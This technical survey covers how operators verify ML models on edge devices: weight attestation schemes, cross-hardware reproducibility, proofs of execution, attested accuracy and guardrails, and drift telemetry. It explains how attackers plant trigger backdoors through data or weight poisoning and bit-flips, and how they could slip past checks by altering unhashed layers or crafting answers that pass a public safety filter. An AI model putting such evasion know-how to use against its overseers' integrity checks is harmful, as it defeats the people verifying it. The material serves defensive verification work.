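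Zhang and colleagues calculate that an attacker who alters 4 of a model's 36 layers has a 61% chance of escaping a round that tests 4 layers, and a 0.7% chance of escaping ten such rounds. This is the same sampling calculation as for blocks, applied to layers. If the attacker alters only one layer, the same formula gives an 89% chance of escaping one round and a 31% chance of escaping ten. Zhang and colleagues tested layers that an attacker had retrained, but a single flipped bit might not disturb a watermark.

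HASHTAG instead hashes only the layers where a change would do the most harm, and does so while the model runs. Its hash is 8 bits long. Changing one weight always changes the hash, but changing two or more has a 1 in 256 chance of leaving it the same. On a Jetson TX2 the check took between 0.1 and 1.8 milliseconds. Hashing one to five layers caught a bit-flip attack in all 50 runs on each model. But that attack seeks out the most harmful bits, which tend to be in the layers that HASHTAG checks. Javaheripi and Koushanfar excluded random flips because these rarely reduce accuracy. Alsharkawy and colleagues note that an attacker could plant a backdoor by retraining only the layers that HASHTAG does not hash.

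*AID* (2021), by Aramoon, Chen and Qu, checks only the model's answers. It generates test inputs close to the boundary between two of the approved model's classes, so a small change in the weights is likely to change the answer. With at most four of these inputs, it detected eight kinds of tampering and raised no false alarms. But the inputs are fixed in advance, so an attacker who learns them can store the right answers. Alsharkawy and colleagues add that the approach relies on boundaries between classes, which text-generating models do not have.

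### TrustSeed

TrustSeed, published by Alsharkawy and colleagues at the DATE 2026 conference, is designed to check a whole language model by running it once. The verifier keeps a clean copy of the model and sends the device a random token and a random seed, a number from which both sides can generate the same random choices. The verifier encrypts the seed so that only the device's TEE can read it.

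The TEE uses the seed to choose a set of weights and temporarily alters them. The device then runs the model once on the token. The TEE hashes the output of the model's final hidden layer together with the output distribution (the probability the model gives to each possible answer), signs the hash and sends it back. Meanwhile the verifier makes the same alterations to its clean copy of the model, runs it on the same token and compares its own hash with the TEE's. Afterwards the TEE uses the seed to undo its changes.

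The temporary alterations stop an attacker from preparing answers in advance. Without them, someone with a clean copy of GPT-2 could store the right answer for every one of its tokens, since there are only about 50,000. The TEE changes each chosen weight relative to its current value instead of overwriting it, so if the seed picks a weight that an attacker has altered, the tampering still affects the result.

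Alsharkawy and colleagues tried altering between 100 and 2,000 weights to decide how many to use. Even in the worst of 1,000 runs, altering 100 weights changed about 25% of the output bits and altering 700 changed about 30%, with little further change beyond that. Unrelated outputs would differ in 50% of their bits. The researchers calculate that a 30% change leaves 0.88 bits of uncertainty per output bit, far too much for anyone to guess the full output.

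In tests, TrustSeed detected every bit-flip, data poisoning and weight poisoning attack. The bit-flip attacks flipped the bits that would harm RoBERTa and GPT-2 Medium most. The data poisoning attacks retrained the same two models on 2,000 examples, 10% of which contained a trigger and a false label. The weight poisoning attacks edited 2% of the weights of GPT-2 XL, using only 15 examples. Both kinds of poisoning created backdoors that worked every time the trigger appeared and barely affected accuracy on ordinary text.

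They compared its speed with that of PReFeR, a 2023 attestation protocol, which they set to hash the entire model. The table shows how many times longer the full hash took.

| Machine | RoBERTa | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano | 11 | 7 | – |
| Jetson AGX Orin | 11.6 | – | 30 |
| Workstation with an RTX 3090 GPU | 41 | – | 127 |

The advantage is greatest on the workstation because a powerful GPU can do much of an inference in parallel, while an ordinary hash has to process the data in order. A hash tree can also be computed in parallel, so using one would probably narrow the gap. TrustSeed would save little time on a 40 MB detector, which takes a few hundredths of a second to hash, but it would save more on language models of several gigabytes.

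Alsharkawy and colleagues say that TrustSeed reliably detects even single-bit alterations, but in their tests it did so only when they chose the bits for maximum harm. When they flipped the top bit of one randomly chosen weight, TrustSeed detected the change in only about 70% of 1,000 trials. Detection reached 100% with seven flips. Flipping a lower bit usually changes a weight less, so the detection rate for a bit chosen at random from any position is probably below 70%.

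Some of the misses may occur because a single token does not use every weight. A language model has a table with one row of weights for each token, and it looks up only the rows for the tokens in its input. GPT-2 uses the same table again to calculate its output, but a text classifier such as RoBERTa does not. In such a classifier, an attacker could alter only the row for a trigger word, and TrustSeed would probably miss the change unless the verifier sent that token. Longer inputs would use more rows, but the table has tens of thousands.

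TrustSeed also assumes that the attacker cannot break into the TEE. Even with an intact TEE, an attacker might intercept the altered weights, apply the same alterations to a clean copy of the model, and return the answer from that copy. Alsharkawy and colleagues argue that this would take long enough for the check to time out, but they cite earlier timing research rather than measuring it. Setting the time limit over a mobile network would be as hard as it is for other timing-based attestation, and the Jetson's power modes would make response times vary more. The limit would have to be loose enough to pass honest cameras but too tight for the attacker to run the clean copy.

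### Do two machines compute the same numbers?

In TrustSeed, the verifier compares hashes, so the method works only if an honest device and the verifier get exactly the same result. Alsharkawy and colleagues state that the same input and weights always produce identical outputs. This is true in exact arithmetic, but computers round after each calculation, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A GPU splits a long sum into many parts and adds them in an order that depends on its design.

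*OPEN-1B* (2026), a report on a fully auditable training run, distinguishes determinism from reproducibility. A deterministic program gives the same result each time on one machine, while a reproducible one gives the same result, bit for bit, on different hardware. Many machine-learning frameworks have a deterministic mode, but that mode does not make results reproducible.

Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran seven test multiplications on three types of NVIDIA server GPU, using NVIDIA's standard software at 32-bit precision. None gave identical bits on all three. When two GPUs gave different results, 88% to 99% of the output numbers differed, though by no more than about five millionths of the output's scale. These differences would always change a hash, even though they rarely change a model's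 answer.

Their solution fixes the order of the additions and avoids tensor cores, the GPU's special circuits for multiplying matrices. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that tensor cores use internal steps that vary between designs and are only partly visible to programmers. With ordinary arithmetic in a fixed order, all seven multiplications matched on all three GPUs. This covers the layers that do most of the calculation, but not every step of a language model, and Cooper and colleagues did not test Jetson modules. *Verde* (2025) also rewrites common machine-learning operations so that their order stays the same across hardware. *EigenAI* (2026) takes the simpler approach of requiring a single type of GPU.

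On Arm processors, the number format affects whether outputs match more than the type of chip does. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra, 2026) reports tests of a small image classifier on four Raspberry Pi boards with three processor designs. With 32-bit weights and the standard software path, all 1,000 outputs were identical on every board. Switching one board, a Raspberry Pi 5, to XNNPACK, a faster library for the same calculations, changed all 1,000 outputs but none of the predicted labels. An operator comparing output hashes would have seen 1,000 mismatches even though the model was unchanged.

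With 8-bit integer weights, the outputs matched in every combination, because adding integers involves no rounding. Two larger classifiers, MobileNetV2 and ResNet50V2, also gave identical 8-bit outputs on two Arm processors that use different instructions, across 500 images each. This does not hold on every PC, because some Intel-type processors use an instruction that caps intermediate sums when they grow too large, which can change the output. A verifier on an ordinary server might therefore compute a different output than an honest Arm device does, even for an 8-bit model.

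Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra also found that one version of their software accepted a request to use XNNPACK without an error and then ran the standard path instead. An operator who checks outputs should therefore record which path the program actually used.

For the shop cameras, the safest way to use a check like TrustSeed would be to calculate the expected answers on an Orin Nano in the company's office that runs exactly the same software as the cameras. If the company adapted the method to its detector, with a random image instead of a token, each answer would take about 22 milliseconds. One module could produce answers for all 10,000 cameras in under four minutes, plus the time needed to alter and restore the weights. During a software update, the company would need a reference module for each version.

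The verifier could instead accept small differences, but then the device would have to send the numbers rather than a hash, and an attacker could hide a small change within the tolerance. Rounding could also cause errors when the TEE undoes its alterations, because scaling a 32-bit weight up and then back down does not always return exactly the original value. Even a tiny error could make the next check fail. The TEE can avoid this by saving the original values, which takes less than 3 KB for 700 weights.

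### Two linked tokens for microcontrollers

Models on microcontrollers are small enough that hashing the whole model is practical. *Secure Tiny Machine Learning on Edge Devices* (2025), from researchers at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, describes a method that attests the device and the model separately. The test board had an STM32H573 microcontroller with 2 MB of permanent storage, 640 KB of working memory and a circuit that speeds up hashing. It ran models that detect unusual machine sounds.

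The device answers a request with two Entity Attestation Tokens. The platform token, signed with the chip maker's key, describes the chip and its software. The model token, signed with a key from the device maker or another company, gives the model's version, its source and a hash of the whole model file. The model token also contains a hash of the platform token, so an attacker cannot combine a healthy device's platform token with a model token from another device. Because the tokens are separate, a company can add information about its model without changing the chip maker's protected software.

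The platform token took 15.2 milliseconds to create. The complete pair of tokens took 27.8 milliseconds and totaled 1,084 bytes when the device used a model hash stored in advance and left out the description of the model's layers. The researchers assumed that one inference takes 15 to 20 milliseconds, so an occasional check causes little delay. Hashing the model afresh and including the layers made attestation take up to six times as long as an inference. The layer description also brought the largest model's token to 9,468 bytes with text labels, or 4,218 with numeric ones.

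A hash stored at the factory shows only which model the maker installed, so the device has to hash the model again to detect later changes. On this board the model is part of the application's firmware, which secure boot already checks at every startup, so the new hash is mainly useful for detecting changes made while the device is running.

Even a fresh hash depends on the program that supplies the data. The application that runs the model also handles attestation requests, and it runs outside the chip's protected area. The protected software hashes the model in 12 KB pieces that pass through a shared buffer. An intruder who took over the application after startup might be able to supply pieces of a clean copy while the device ran an altered model. Having the protected software read the model directly from the memory used for inference would prevent this.

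## How can it prove that a result came from that model?

Suppose a shop camera passes every check so far. Its quote shows the approved software, and a fresh hash of the weights in memory matches the reference value. The camera reports that 412 people visited the shop today, but neither check shows that the model produced that number. An intruder who got in after startup could leave the model untouched, never run it, and send a made-up count.

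*A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices* (De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2019) explains why attestation alone can't prove that a result came from the approved program. The program may never run, or may start and never finish. Malware may alter it, let it run, and restore the original before the next check. Even if the program runs properly, other software can change its output before the device sends it.

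### Proof of execution

A proof of execution is authenticated evidence that a particular piece of code ran from start to finish on a particular device and produced a particular output. The verifier sends a request that names the code and includes a nonce. The device then runs the code, while its root of trust monitors the run and aborts the proof if anything interferes. If the run finishes, the root of trust signs a statement covering the code, the nonce, the input and the output. The verifier checks the signature and compares each item with what it expected.

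The idea took its current form in *APEX* (De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues, 2020), the published version of the 2019 work. An earlier design called SMART attested the code and then jumped to its first instruction, which showed only that the code had started. APEX runs the code first and attests it afterwards. A small added circuit controls a one-bit flag that software cannot write to. The circuit sets the flag when the processor enters the code at its first instruction, and clears it if another program interrupts the run or changes the code or its output. The proof is a keyed hash that includes the flag, so the verifier will reject it if malware has interfered.

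APEX is meant for very small chips such as the MSP430, which has a few kilobytes of working memory and costs about a tenth as much as the cheapest TPM. The extra circuit adds only about 2% to the chip's registers and 12% to its logic blocks. But it has to be part of the processor, so a company can't add it to microcontrollers it has already bought. The researchers tested it on a reprogrammable chip.

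### An image classifier on a microcontroller

*VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) proves inferences on an ordinary microcontroller using TrustZone-M, the microcontroller version of Arm's TrustZone. TrustZone-M divides the chip into a secure world, which holds the keys, and a normal world, which runs everything else. The test board has a 110 MHz processor, 192 KB of working memory for the normal world and 64 KB for the secure world. The model is a 76 KB ResNet image classifier.

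VECODI keeps the inference code and the model in normal-world memory, because running the whole model in the secure world would take 76 KB and only 64 KB is available. It would also put a large inference library next to the device's keys, where a mistake in the library could expose them. While the code and model are idle, the secure world marks their memory as secure, and any attempt by other software to read or change it causes a hardware fault. When a valid request arrives, the secure world switches off interrupts, opens the memory and starts the inference code. The chip has only one core, so no other program can run until the inference ends. The secure world then erases the temporary data and locks the memory again. The inference code never gains access to the secure world, so a flaw in it can't expose the keys.

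VECODI proves the execution of a program that reads the sensor and immediately runs the model on what it read, so malware has no chance to swap the picture in between. The proof covers the program, the model's identifier, the settings, a request counter and the result. The proof does not include the picture, which the verifier doesn't need. A shop camera that worked this way could prove its visitor count without sending anyone's image.

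The request counter also lets the model provider limit how many inferences a customer may run. This slows down an attacker who tries to copy a model by asking it thousands of questions and training another model on the answers. The counter takes the place of a nonce, so the verifier must get its current value from a trusted source, such as the provider.

Kiri and colleagues found that VECODI added 0.83 ms, or 0.07%, to an inference, raising the average over 100 runs from 1,160.93 ms to 1,161.76 ms. These runs used an image stored on the chip. With pictures from a camera, the average over ten runs rose from 1,427.57 ms to 1,428.42 ms. They also tried one attack of each type, including reading the protected memory, replaying an old request and exceeding the limit, and the chip blocked all of them. They did not consider attackers who tamper with the hardware.

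### What the 0.07% leaves out

Signing the proof takes another 230.38 ms, about a fifth of the inference time. The comparison omits this time because the baseline device also signs its results. That is a fair way to measure the overhead of memory protection, but for an operator whose sensors currently send unsigned results, signing would add the full 230 ms.

| Operation | Time | When the device does it |
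|---|---|---|
| Register a user and a limit | 457 ms | When the provider changes either |
| Load and lock the program and model | 77 ms | Probably once per session |
| Check the request and run the inference | 1,162 ms | For every result |
| Sign the proof | 230 ms | For every proved result |
| Erase and unlock | 3 ms | Probably once per session |

Checking requests may take even longer. Registering a user, which involves little more than verifying one signature, takes 457 ms. The inference step and the baseline both begin by verifying a signature, so comparing them leaves out this time too. If verification takes about as long during inference as during registration, the model itself needs only about 700 ms, and a device that now just runs its model and reports the answer would take about twice as long with VECODI.

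Kiri and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce this overhead. The device could use symmetric keys, though everyone who checks proofs could then forge them. It could also take several readings in one run and sign all the results together. With ten pictures per signature, signing would take 23 ms per picture.

The baseline puts 34,865 lines of code in the secure world, nearly all of it the inference library, while VECODI's four main functions need 1,523, or 4.4% as many. Both versions also rely on the chip's existing secure firmware for cryptography. VECODI therefore has a smaller trusted computing base for keeping the device's keys safe, but trusting that a result is what the approved model would produce still requires trusting the inference library. Kiri and colleagues acknowledge that a vulnerability in that library could compromise the result, even though the secure world would stay intact.

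Switching off interrupts prevents the microcontroller from responding to anything else for most of a second. This may be fine for a camera that counts visitors, but not for a controller that also has to stop a motor.

*Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2025) presents PEARTS, a system that lets other tasks interrupt a proved run on the same type of chip. It works with unmodified FreeRTOS, a common operating system for microcontrollers. During each pause, PEARTS guards the proved task's code, memory and sensor settings, and checks that the task resumes at the right instruction. It also has to show the verifier where each interruption happened and how long it lasted, because a compromised operating system could spoil a reading by delaying the task or waking it before the sensor was ready. Joia Neto and colleagues describe the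 overhead as relatively small. Kiri and colleagues leave support for interrupts as a possible extension.

### The whole model in a TEE, or only part of it

Larger devices can put the whole model inside a TEE and have the TEE sign each result. Phones and boards with the older form of TrustZone often have too little room in the TEE for this. *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2025) gives a limit of 32 MB for OP-TEE, a widely used TrustZone operating system, and notes that vendors often do not let TrustZone programs use the GPU. The 40 MB detector in the shop cameras would not fit, and without a GPU it would probably be too slow.

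Arm's newer Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) creates protected virtual machines called realms, which can be much larger. Abdollahi and colleagues ran eight models in a realm, from a 9 MB image classifier to a 1.2 GB chat model, and compared each with the same model in an ordinary virtual machine. The realm needed 17% to 22% more instructions per inference. No CCA hardware existed at the time, so they counted instructions in Arm's software simulator. The simulator does not accurately model caches or memory delays, so the researchers warn against treating the figures as the slowdown on a real chip. The models ran only on the CPU. The shop cameras would need a GPU, which Arm planned to let realms use.

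A realm's attestation report covers its contents at startup and the firmware beneath it, so the program inside would still have to sign each result. In this set-up an ordinary app passes each picture to the realm, and malware could substitute another picture on the way. VECODI avoids this by reading the sensor itself.

*Beyond Training* rates attested inference inside TEEs as "near-term" for cloud services. Several providers already have the hardware but have not yet built it into the AI services they sell.

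Many researchers have tried splitting the model instead. The TEE runs a few sensitive layers, and the rest run in ordinary memory with full access to the processor or GPU. This saves secure memory, but the exposed layers can reveal more than the designers expected. Abdollahi and colleagues cite 2024 work by Zhang, Gong and colleagues, which found that even part of a model's weights can reveal information about its training data. Attacks that exploit this work best when the attacker also has a similar public model or dataset, which is common because companies often start from a public model.

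Splitting a model between ordinary memory and the TEE also does little to prove that a result came from that model. An intruder who controls ordinary memory can change the numbers that the exposed layers pass to the TEE, and the TEE will finish the calculation with them. Kiri and colleagues compared four earlier split or shielded designs for TrustZone and found that none let a verifier detect a forged result.

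VECODI encrypts only the model's last three layers, 39 KB of the 76 KB, and leaves the others readable in storage. It checks and locks all the layers before running, so the proof covers the whole model. A provider worried about leakage could encrypt everything. Loading time grew steadily with the size of the encrypted part, from 19 ms for 5 KB to 77 ms for 39.5 KB. On that trend, loading the fully encrypted model would take about 140 ms, if the chip had enough working memory left for the calculation.

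### Proofs that need no trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof can show that an output follows from a given model and input without revealing the weights. The device turns the calculation into a large set of equations and produces a proof that it knows values satisfying all of them. Anyone can check the proof without trusting a chip maker, which would remove the largest assumption in all the designs above. However, producing the proof takes far more computation than running the model.

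*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 experiment by Garg and colleagues in which proving one pass of training over about 262,000 records took 72 seconds for logistic regression, one of the simplest models in use. The figure is old and concerns training, so it is a poor guide to how long proving a single inference takes now, but it shows why proofs were impractical for neural networks at the time. The functions between a network's layers are especially hard to express as equations because they are not simple sums and products. Kiri and colleagues also consider cryptographic techniques too demanding for power-constrained devices, which seems a safe judgment for a microcontroller that needs 230 ms for one signature.

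### Attesting how accurate a model is

Proof that a result came from a certain model is more useful if the verifier also knows how good that model is. In property attestation, a TEE runs a test and signs the outcome, so others can rely on it without repeating the test. Duddu and colleagues' Laminator does this with Intel's SGX, a TEE for PC and server processors. A program inside the TEE runs the model on a test dataset, then signs a hash of the model, a hash of the dataset and the accuracy. In their experiments, hashing and signing added at most 0.35% to the running time, because they happen once while the test may process thousands of examples.

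A verifier can link such a statement to a proof of inference because both contain the hash of the model. The shop company could test its detector once, on a server in its office, and obtain a signed statement that the model with this hash finds 93% of the people in a set of test videos. A camera's proof would then only have to include the same hash. The company could also ask an outside body to certify the test videos, since 93% on easy videos means little.

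*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends property attestation to language models, which need a GPU. It uses a protected virtual machine on an Intel server with an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre GPU that can attest to its own firmware and settings. The signed statement for one inference covers the question, the model, the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), the answer and evidence about the GPU. For a conversation, it also covers the earlier exchanges, since these affect the answer.

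They report an overhead below 11% for common operations, but they measure it against the same machine already running in protected mode, so it excludes the overhead of that mode. They also divide the added time by the total time rather than by the baseline, which makes large overheads look smaller. When a dataset was too big for memory and the program had to hash each record as it read it from disk, one analysis took 577 minutes instead of 332, which is 74% longer, but they list the overhead as 42.5%.

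Laminator shows why a camera shouldn't attest every frame separately. Attesting a single inference added 39% to 3,955% to the time, because one hardware attestation takes 23 to 32 ms and the smallest model ran in under a millisecond. Duddu and colleagues suggest creating a signing key inside the TEE at startup, attesting the key once, and signing each result with it. The remaining overhead is 17% to 117%, calculated from the reported times. The paper lists it as 0.17% to 1.17%, which are fractions mislabelled as percentages.

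Much of that remaining time is spent hashing the model again for every inference, which takes 63 ms for a 37 MB image classifier. A program that kept the model in protected memory could hash it once. On a server processor, each inference would then take about 6 ms and each signature 4 ms. The shop camera has about 11 ms to spare per frame and a much slower processor, so it would do better to sign one summary a minute, covering 1,800 frames.

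### What a proved safety filter does not show

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to safety filters, which check an AI system's inputs and answers and block harmful ones. An online assistant's developer may claim to use a filter without doing so. In the paper's system, a TEE in Amazon's cloud runs a public wrapper program that passes every message through the filter. The TEE signs a hash of the program and of the message and answer. The developer's own instructions to the assistant stay private. Running inside the TEE made answers and checks 34% slower on average, and each signed statement took another 98 ms. Verification caught every change the researchers made to the filter's code, the signed statement or the answer.

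A valid proof shows only that the safety filter checked the answer, and the filter can be wrong. In their own tests, Llama Guard 3, one of the filters, caught only 54% of the unsafe messages in a public test set, and 41% of the messages it flagged as unsafe were harmless. Because the filter has to be public for users to verify it, a dishonest developer can study it and craft harmful answers that pass.

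The wrapper also sends requests over the internet to the filter and the assistant's main model, which other companies run outside the TEE. The proof shows that the wrapper called those services and used their replies, but not which weights the companies ran.

A shop camera could have the same problem with a program that blurs faces before storing an image. A proof of execution would show that the approved program processed the image. But if the program doesn't recognise a face in profile, the stored image will show that face clearly, and the proof will still be valid.

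### A proved result can still be wrong

Duddu and colleagues write that attestation "guarantees the computations done, not their correctness". The same applies to every method in this section, including zero-knowledge proofs. If the approved model mistakes a coat rack for a customer, a valid proof will still confirm that the wrong count came from that model.

An attested accuracy score is useful only to the extent that the test videos resemble conditions in the shop. The 93% in the example was measured on one set of videos, and it stays attached to the model's hash however much the shop changes. The camera that was knocked towards the ceiling lights would still send its count of 40 with a valid proof.

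## What should telemetry record about a model in service?

A valid proof can accompany a wrong count, so the operator also needs telemetry. A device could send many readings besides the count. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 136 academic and industry works. The infrastructure readings it lists include processor use, memory and network traffic, but not temperature or clock speed, probably because most of the systems run in data centres. Temperature and clock speed explain many faults on edge devices.

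### Signals in four layers

Telemetry can describe the device, the runtime that executes the model, the model itself, and the outcome of its answers in the real world.

| Layer | Signal | A fault it reveals | A fault it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | Temperature | A blocked fan | A dirty lens |
| Device | Clock speed | A changed power mode | Slow software on a fast chip |
| Device | Free memory | A leak, days before a crash | Wrong answers |
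| Device | Power draw | A model that has stopped running | A model running on useless pictures |
| Runtime | Latency percentiles | Occasional very slow frames | Fast, wrong answers |
| Runtime | Dropped frames | An overloaded device | A frozen sensor that repeats one picture |
| Runtime | Processor used for each layer | Fallback from the GPU to the CPU | Errors in the GPU's own code |
| Model | Confidence | Unfamiliar pictures | Confident mistakes |
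| Model | Class mix | A class that has vanished | Errors that cancel out |
| Model | Input statistics | Darkness, blur, a moved camera | New objects in normal light |
| Model | Embeddings | New kinds of scene | Details the network ignores |
| Outcome | User corrections | Mistakes that people notice | Mistakes that nobody notices |
| Outcome | Delayed labels | A real loss of accuracy | Anything since the last labels arrived |

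Device readings are most useful in combination. Suppose a shop camera's time per frame rises from 22 to 35 milliseconds, above its limit of 33. A high temperature with a low clock speed points to throttling, in which the chip slows down to cool off. A low clock speed at a normal temperature suggests that someone changed the power mode. If both readings are normal, the cause is more likely to be software. Free memory gives an earlier warning, since a program that leaks 5 MB an hour takes about 17 days to use up 2 GB.

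Average latency can hide slow frames. If 95% of frames take 22 milliseconds and 5% take 60, the average is about 24, which looks fine. The 99th percentile, the time within which 99% of frames finish, is 60. A camera running at 30 frames a second would have about 130,000 of these slow frames a day.

Fallback happens when the accelerator cannot run part of a model, so the software runs that part on the CPU. In tests for *ML-EXray*, a tool for finding faults in deployed models, Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues (2021) found that MobileNetV2 took 17 milliseconds per image on a Pixel 4 phone with the GPU and 128 without it. A complete fallback is therefore obvious from latency. If only a few layers fall back, the delay may be too small to notice, so the runtime should record which processor actually ran each layer. This can differ from the processor the program requested, as it did in the Raspberry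 Pi tests.

Device and runtime readings give little indication of whether a model's answers are right. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) note in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* that a model's performance can decline when its data change, even if processor and memory readings stay normal.

Measurements at the model layer relate more directly to the model's answers. The shop detector gives each box a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the scores often fall when pictures become unfamiliar. Simple input statistics, such as average brightness and sharpness, would have caught the knocked camera within minutes. An embedding is a list of numbers, computed in one of a network's last layers, that summarises what the picture contains. *Legilimens* (Ramanujam, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared neighbouring three-minute scenes in drone and dashcam video and found that their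 embeddings were often close even when the pixels differed greatly. An alarm based on embeddings should therefore react less to weather and lighting than one based on pixels.

Outcome signals are the most direct evidence of accuracy, but they arrive late or cover only some mistakes. A shop manager will probably notice a visitor count of 40 on a busy day, but not a count of 870 when the true number is 900. Till receipts arrive every day but leave out visitors who bought nothing.

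An average can also hide a failure that affects a small group, as Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, a survey of 94 studies. If 1% of visitors use a wheelchair and the detector misses half of them, the daily count drops from 900 to about 895. The company would find this only by measuring accuracy for that group separately. It also needs to store the model's hash, the software version and the power mode with every reading so that it can later tell which cameras had these in common.

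### Language models on devices

Telemetry should record both time to first token and tokens per second, because a language model produces its answer one token at a time. Time to first token is how long the user waits before anything appears, and consists mostly of loading the model, if it is not already in memory, and reading the prompt. Tokens per second measures the speed after that. A phone that reads 500 tokens a second and writes 10 takes 4 seconds to read a 2,000-token prompt and another 20 seconds to write a 200-token answer. The app should also record the prompt's length, because adding a long document to every prompt raises time to first token even though the phone is no slower. If tokens per second fall steadily during a long answer, the phone may be overheating.

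The share of requests that the model refuses can reveal a bad update. A jump from 2% to 9% overnight suggests that a new version or a new system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) has made the model too cautious, although users may have started asking different things. The refusal rate doesn't count harmful requests that the model wrongly answered. It also depends on how the app recognises a refusal, since a search for phrases like "I can't help" will miss a polite change of subject.

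Many assistants also make tool calls, in which the model asks another program to do something, such as set an alarm. The app can record how many calls have the right format and how many succeed. These figures show when a model starts producing malformed requests, for example after the developer compresses its weights to a smaller number format. They don't detect a well-formed call that sets the alarm for the wrong day, so it is also useful to record when a user cancels an alarm within seconds, which may mean the call was wrong.

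Tools built for cloud language models may leave out the device readings that explain these numbers. In Heavybit's *Why On-Device Inference Needs Custom Observability*, a developer building a monitoring tool for phones says two popular cloud tools did not give him the coverage he needed. The article lists device generation, operating system version, heat and memory limits as the new variables on phones. The developer has a product to promote, but the gap he describes matches the one in Naveed and colleagues' list.

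### Measuring drift without labels

Leest and colleagues distinguish three kinds of drift. In feature drift, the inputs change, as when shoppers start wearing winter coats. In prediction drift, the model's outputs change, for example because it detects fewer people. In concept drift, the right answer for the same input changes, as when the company decides that staff in uniform no longer count as visitors. A device without labels has only inputs and predictions, so it can measure feature drift and prediction drift but not concept drift.

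One common measure is the population stability index (PSI). The operator sorts a quantity such as confidence into bins and compares each bin's share in a reference period, p, with its share now, q:

PSI = Σ (q − p) · ln(q / p)

Suppose the detector's confidence scores fall into three bins, and some of them move from the top bin to the lower two.

| Confidence | Reference share p | Current share q | (q − p) · ln(q / p) |
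|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 × 0.693 = 0.069 |
| Medium | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 × 0.405 = 0.041 |
| High | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.2 × −0.336 = 0.067 |

The index is the sum of the last column, about 0.18. A rule of thumb from credit scoring treats values below 0.1 as stable and values above 0.25 as a major change, so 0.18 would justify looking at some pictures but not an emergency response. The rule doesn't account for sample size: with ten bins and 100 new detections, chance alone gives an index of about 0.09. An empty bin makes the index infinite, so programs usually replace the zero with a small number, and the result depends on the number chosen.

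A related measure, Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, is Σ q · ln(q / p), and its value changes if p and q swap places. In the example it is 0.092 one way and 0.085 the other, and the two add up to the stability index. Both measures ignore the order of the bins, so detections that move from the top bin to the one below count the same as detections that move to the bottom bin, if the shares involved are equal.

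The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test takes the order of the scores into account. It adds up each group's shares from the lowest score upwards and finds the largest gap between the running totals. Here the totals are 0.1 and 0.3 for the reference scores and 0.2 and 0.5 for the current ones, so the largest gap is 0.2. The test normally uses raw scores, without bins, and also gives the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large. With 100 scores in each group, the threshold for significance at the usual 5% level is about 0.19, so a gap of 0.2 is just significant.

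With a million scores in each group, the test's threshold falls to about 0.002. A busy camera would then raise an alarm almost every day over differences too small to matter. Neighbouring frames also show the same people, so their scores are not independent and the test overstates the evidence. Leest and colleagues report that engineers find such tests raise too many alarms. Testing a few hundred scores taken well apart helps, as does requiring a minimum difference between the groups as well as statistical significance.

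For a fleet, the stability index and KL divergence have a practical advantage because each camera only needs to send a count for each bin. Naveed and colleagues' tables list the KS test for input drift in 19 of the 136 works they reviewed, KL divergence in 12 and the stability index in 9. Six of those 9 are industry sources, which make up only about a quarter of the review.

### Drift and accuracy can come apart

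The main objection to drift tests is that they measure shifts in the data rather than model failures. Leest and colleagues cite engineers' reports that many shifts are harmless and that some failures cause no detectable shift. In their example, visits by younger users to a shopping site suddenly drop, triggering an alarm on a model that predicts which customers will leave. The cause may be harmless, such as an advertising campaign that brought in more older shoppers. If a competitor's sale changed how young people shop, the model needs retraining. If someone changed the format of a log file, the data need repair. The drift statistic would be the same in all three cases.

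Hospital records provide an example of harmless drift. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) trained a model on records from before 2018 to predict which patients would die within 14 days, then tested it on each later half-year. The data shifted over time, but the model's performance barely fell, so an alarm triggered by the shift would have led to a needless investigation.

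Accuracy can also fall without setting off any drift test. The company's new rule about staff is concept drift, but it changes neither the pictures nor the predictions, so the tests can't detect it. They also miss a fault that has been there since installation, such as every camera feeding its detector slightly washed-out pictures, because the reference period contains the fault too.

People can estimate the detector's accuracy by checking a few hundred random pictures. If it is right on 93% of n pictures, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(0.93 × 0.07 / n), which is 2.5 percentage points for 400 pictures and 5 for 100. At ten seconds each, 400 pictures take a little over an hour, which is manageable for one weekly figure for the whole fleet. Doing the same for each of the 10,000 cameras would take about 11,000 hours. The sample has to be random. People often prefer to label pictures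 with low confidence, which is a good way to find training data but makes the model look worse than it is and leaves out its confident mistakes.

A **canary input** is a stored example with a known answer that the device periodically runs through its model. Because the input never changes, a different answer must come from the software, the weights or the hardware. The operator should allow for small rounding differences after a software update, or the update will trigger a false alarm. Canaries bypass the camera, so they cannot detect a dirty lens or a camera knocked out of position. A printed test card fixed at the edge of the camera's view would detect these problems too.

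ML-EXray, which Qiu and colleagues designed in 2021, is an elaborate version of the same idea. It records the model's inputs and outputs, latency, memory and sensor readings such as the phone's orientation. It then replays the same data on a workstation through a pipeline known to be correct, and compares the two runs layer by layer. Routine logging took up to 3 milliseconds per frame on two Pixel phones. The layer-by-layer check took 14 seconds or more, so it is better suited to pre-release tests or investigations than to daily monitoring.

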